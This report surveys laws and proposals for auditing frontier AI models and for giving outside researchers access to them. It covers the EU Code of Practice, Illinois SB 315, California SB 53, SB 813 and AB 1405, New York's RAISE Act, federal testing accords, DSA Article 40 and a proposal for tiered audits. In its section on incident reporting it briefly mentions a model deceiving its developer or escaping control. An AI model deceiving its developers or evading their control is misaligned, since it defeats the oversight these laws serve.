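By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers, so the Code did not bind the makers of many leading open-weight models. The EU AI Act still applies to any model they offer in the EU.

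The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. Under the Code, a developer can provide free access by letting people download the weights. A developer that already publishes its weights may therefore have to provide little else, and the Code doesn't require it to share its prompt sets, graders or incident records.

### The Illinois audit

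In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state with a broad law on frontier AI, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws share most of their definitions and structure, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

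The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of such models must undergo audits only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

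The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of information it removed and why.

This compliance audit doesn't require anyone to attack a model. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and met related duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. The result depends heavily on what the developer promised in that framework. The audit doesn't cover the Act's separate rules on reporting incidents.

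AI companies' existing safety frameworks commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the main purpose of red-teaming. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than its framework requires. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve one that had committed to very little.

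The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Many of the 80 incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI might therefore not qualify, though some could if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

An unaffiliated researcher can read the published documents and report a critical incident to the state, but can't demand access to a model. Incident reports and the auditor's working papers are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2029, the state will publish an annual summary of the incidents, without names. The Act creates no private right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a researcher who thinks a company has redacted too much can only complain to the authorities.

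### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, but neither law gives outsiders a right to test models.

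California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, which assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organisations, and a company that does may choose which one and pay it at market rates.

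Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This gives companies less reason to volunteer, but it also prevents a lenient assessor from shielding them from a claim.

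The other law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From January 2029 they must register, and according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The audit report must list any important gaps in the auditor's access. It goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

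Ordinary red-teaming falls outside AB 1405, because a jailbreak test doesn't assess a company's legal compliance. It is less clear whether the Act covers a researcher who has no client but studies whether a company's safeguards meet California law. The Act defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, but it bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit. The state could clarify this by stating in its regulations that unpaid public-interest research isn't a covered audit.

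Both laws may give outsiders some information about methods. Auditors registered under AB 1405 must describe their procedures and the basis for any claims of accuracy, and the state will publish this. Organisations designated under SB 813 must send summaries of their methods to the agency and the legislature every year. Both groups may withhold trade secrets, which could include the prompts and graders that other testers would most like to see.

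### Federal agreements

Federal testing of AI models has depended on agreements that companies can decline. In May 2026 CAISI extended its testing agreements, which already covered Anthropic and OpenAI, to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government. Hatheway would prefer a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, that publish both their methods and their results.

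On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It gives unaffiliated researchers no right to see a model or an auditor's findings.

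### A researcher's right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is an example of a legal right of access for outside researchers. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

To get data that isn't public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform is based. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The data must be necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce them, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.

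If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously threaten security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept them.

Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, a simpler route to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this route too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including terms of service that barred eligible researchers from scraping public data.

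These cases provide little evidence about access to non-public data, because researchers could not apply for it until 29 October 2025. They also show that a legal right can take years to enforce, as most of the Act's rules had applied to the largest platforms since 2023.

A similar law for AI could let an approved university team request retired test prompts, summaries of misuse logs, or the rules a company used to grade its results. Unlike a safe harbour, this would directly address the shortage of records. The regulator would need experts who could judge whether a prompt set was too dangerous to share. Hobbyists would still be excluded unless the law let an institution sponsor them.

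| Measure | Type of rule | Start | Who picks the outsider | What becomes public | What an unaffiliated researcher gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Outside evaluation and access, for signatories | August 2025; fines under the Act from August 2026 | The company, using published criteria for free access | Summaries where needed | A chance to apply for free, protected access |
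| Illinois SB 315 | Audit and publication | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | The company | Model reports, safety framework and redacted audit | Documents and a way to report incidents |
| California SB 53 | Publication | January 2026 | No outside assessor required | Model reports and safety framework | Documents |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication | January 2027 | No outside assessor required | Similar to California | Documents |
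| California SB 813 | Voluntary verification | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 | The company | The state's criteria | A university could apply to become a verifier |
| California AB 1405 | Rules for auditors | Registration required from January 2029 | The company | A register of auditors and their procedures | A way to report an auditor's misconduct |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | September 2026 | No legal rule | Nothing by law | No right |
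| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Right of access | Non-public data since October 2025 | A national regulator | The researchers' results | Public data from large platforms; other data only through a research organisation |

### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover much more than the Illinois law requires. Auditors would test a company's safety claims against non-public evidence, including model internals, training records, computing use and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm there before it is released. They would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

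The proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible and need further research.

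Findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held. If an auditor approved a model's filters in March and the company replaced them in April, the approval would lapse. An annual report like the one in Illinois could stay on a company's website for months after such a change.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States.

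The proposal also recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. Auditors would be protected only if they followed established best practice, and injured people should still have someone to sue. Companies could correct factual errors in an audit report and keep sensitive details out of the public version, but their boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report.

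Many of the contributors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but their organisations could gain from a law requiring companies to hire auditors.

### Cost, capture and a shortage of auditors

Audits can be too expensive for small open developers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. That is 20 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.08 per cent of the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins. The Illinois threshold therefore mostly solves this problem. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts about it and report critical incidents. But this exemption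 also lets a small company release a dangerous open-weight model without an audit.

Auditors can also be *captured*, meaning that they come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI gave METR its $400,000 of credits for free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. California's conflict-of-interest rules help, but companies still choose their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would remove the incentive to please the client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

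Strict independence rules could worsen the *shortage of auditors*. The Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest". If free credits count as one, METR might not be able to audit OpenAI. Accenture promotes Anthropic's products, which might disqualify its AI business, Faculty, from auditing Anthropic. Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that administering an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 25 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $200,000 a year, which few nonprofits could afford.

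According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses depend on audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The Chamber is right about the need for standards, but the 2029 start date leaves time to write them, and SB 813 sets up working groups to help. SB 813 also lets universities and nonprofits seek designation, so the state could increase the supply of auditors by charging these organizations lower fees and paying to train their staff.
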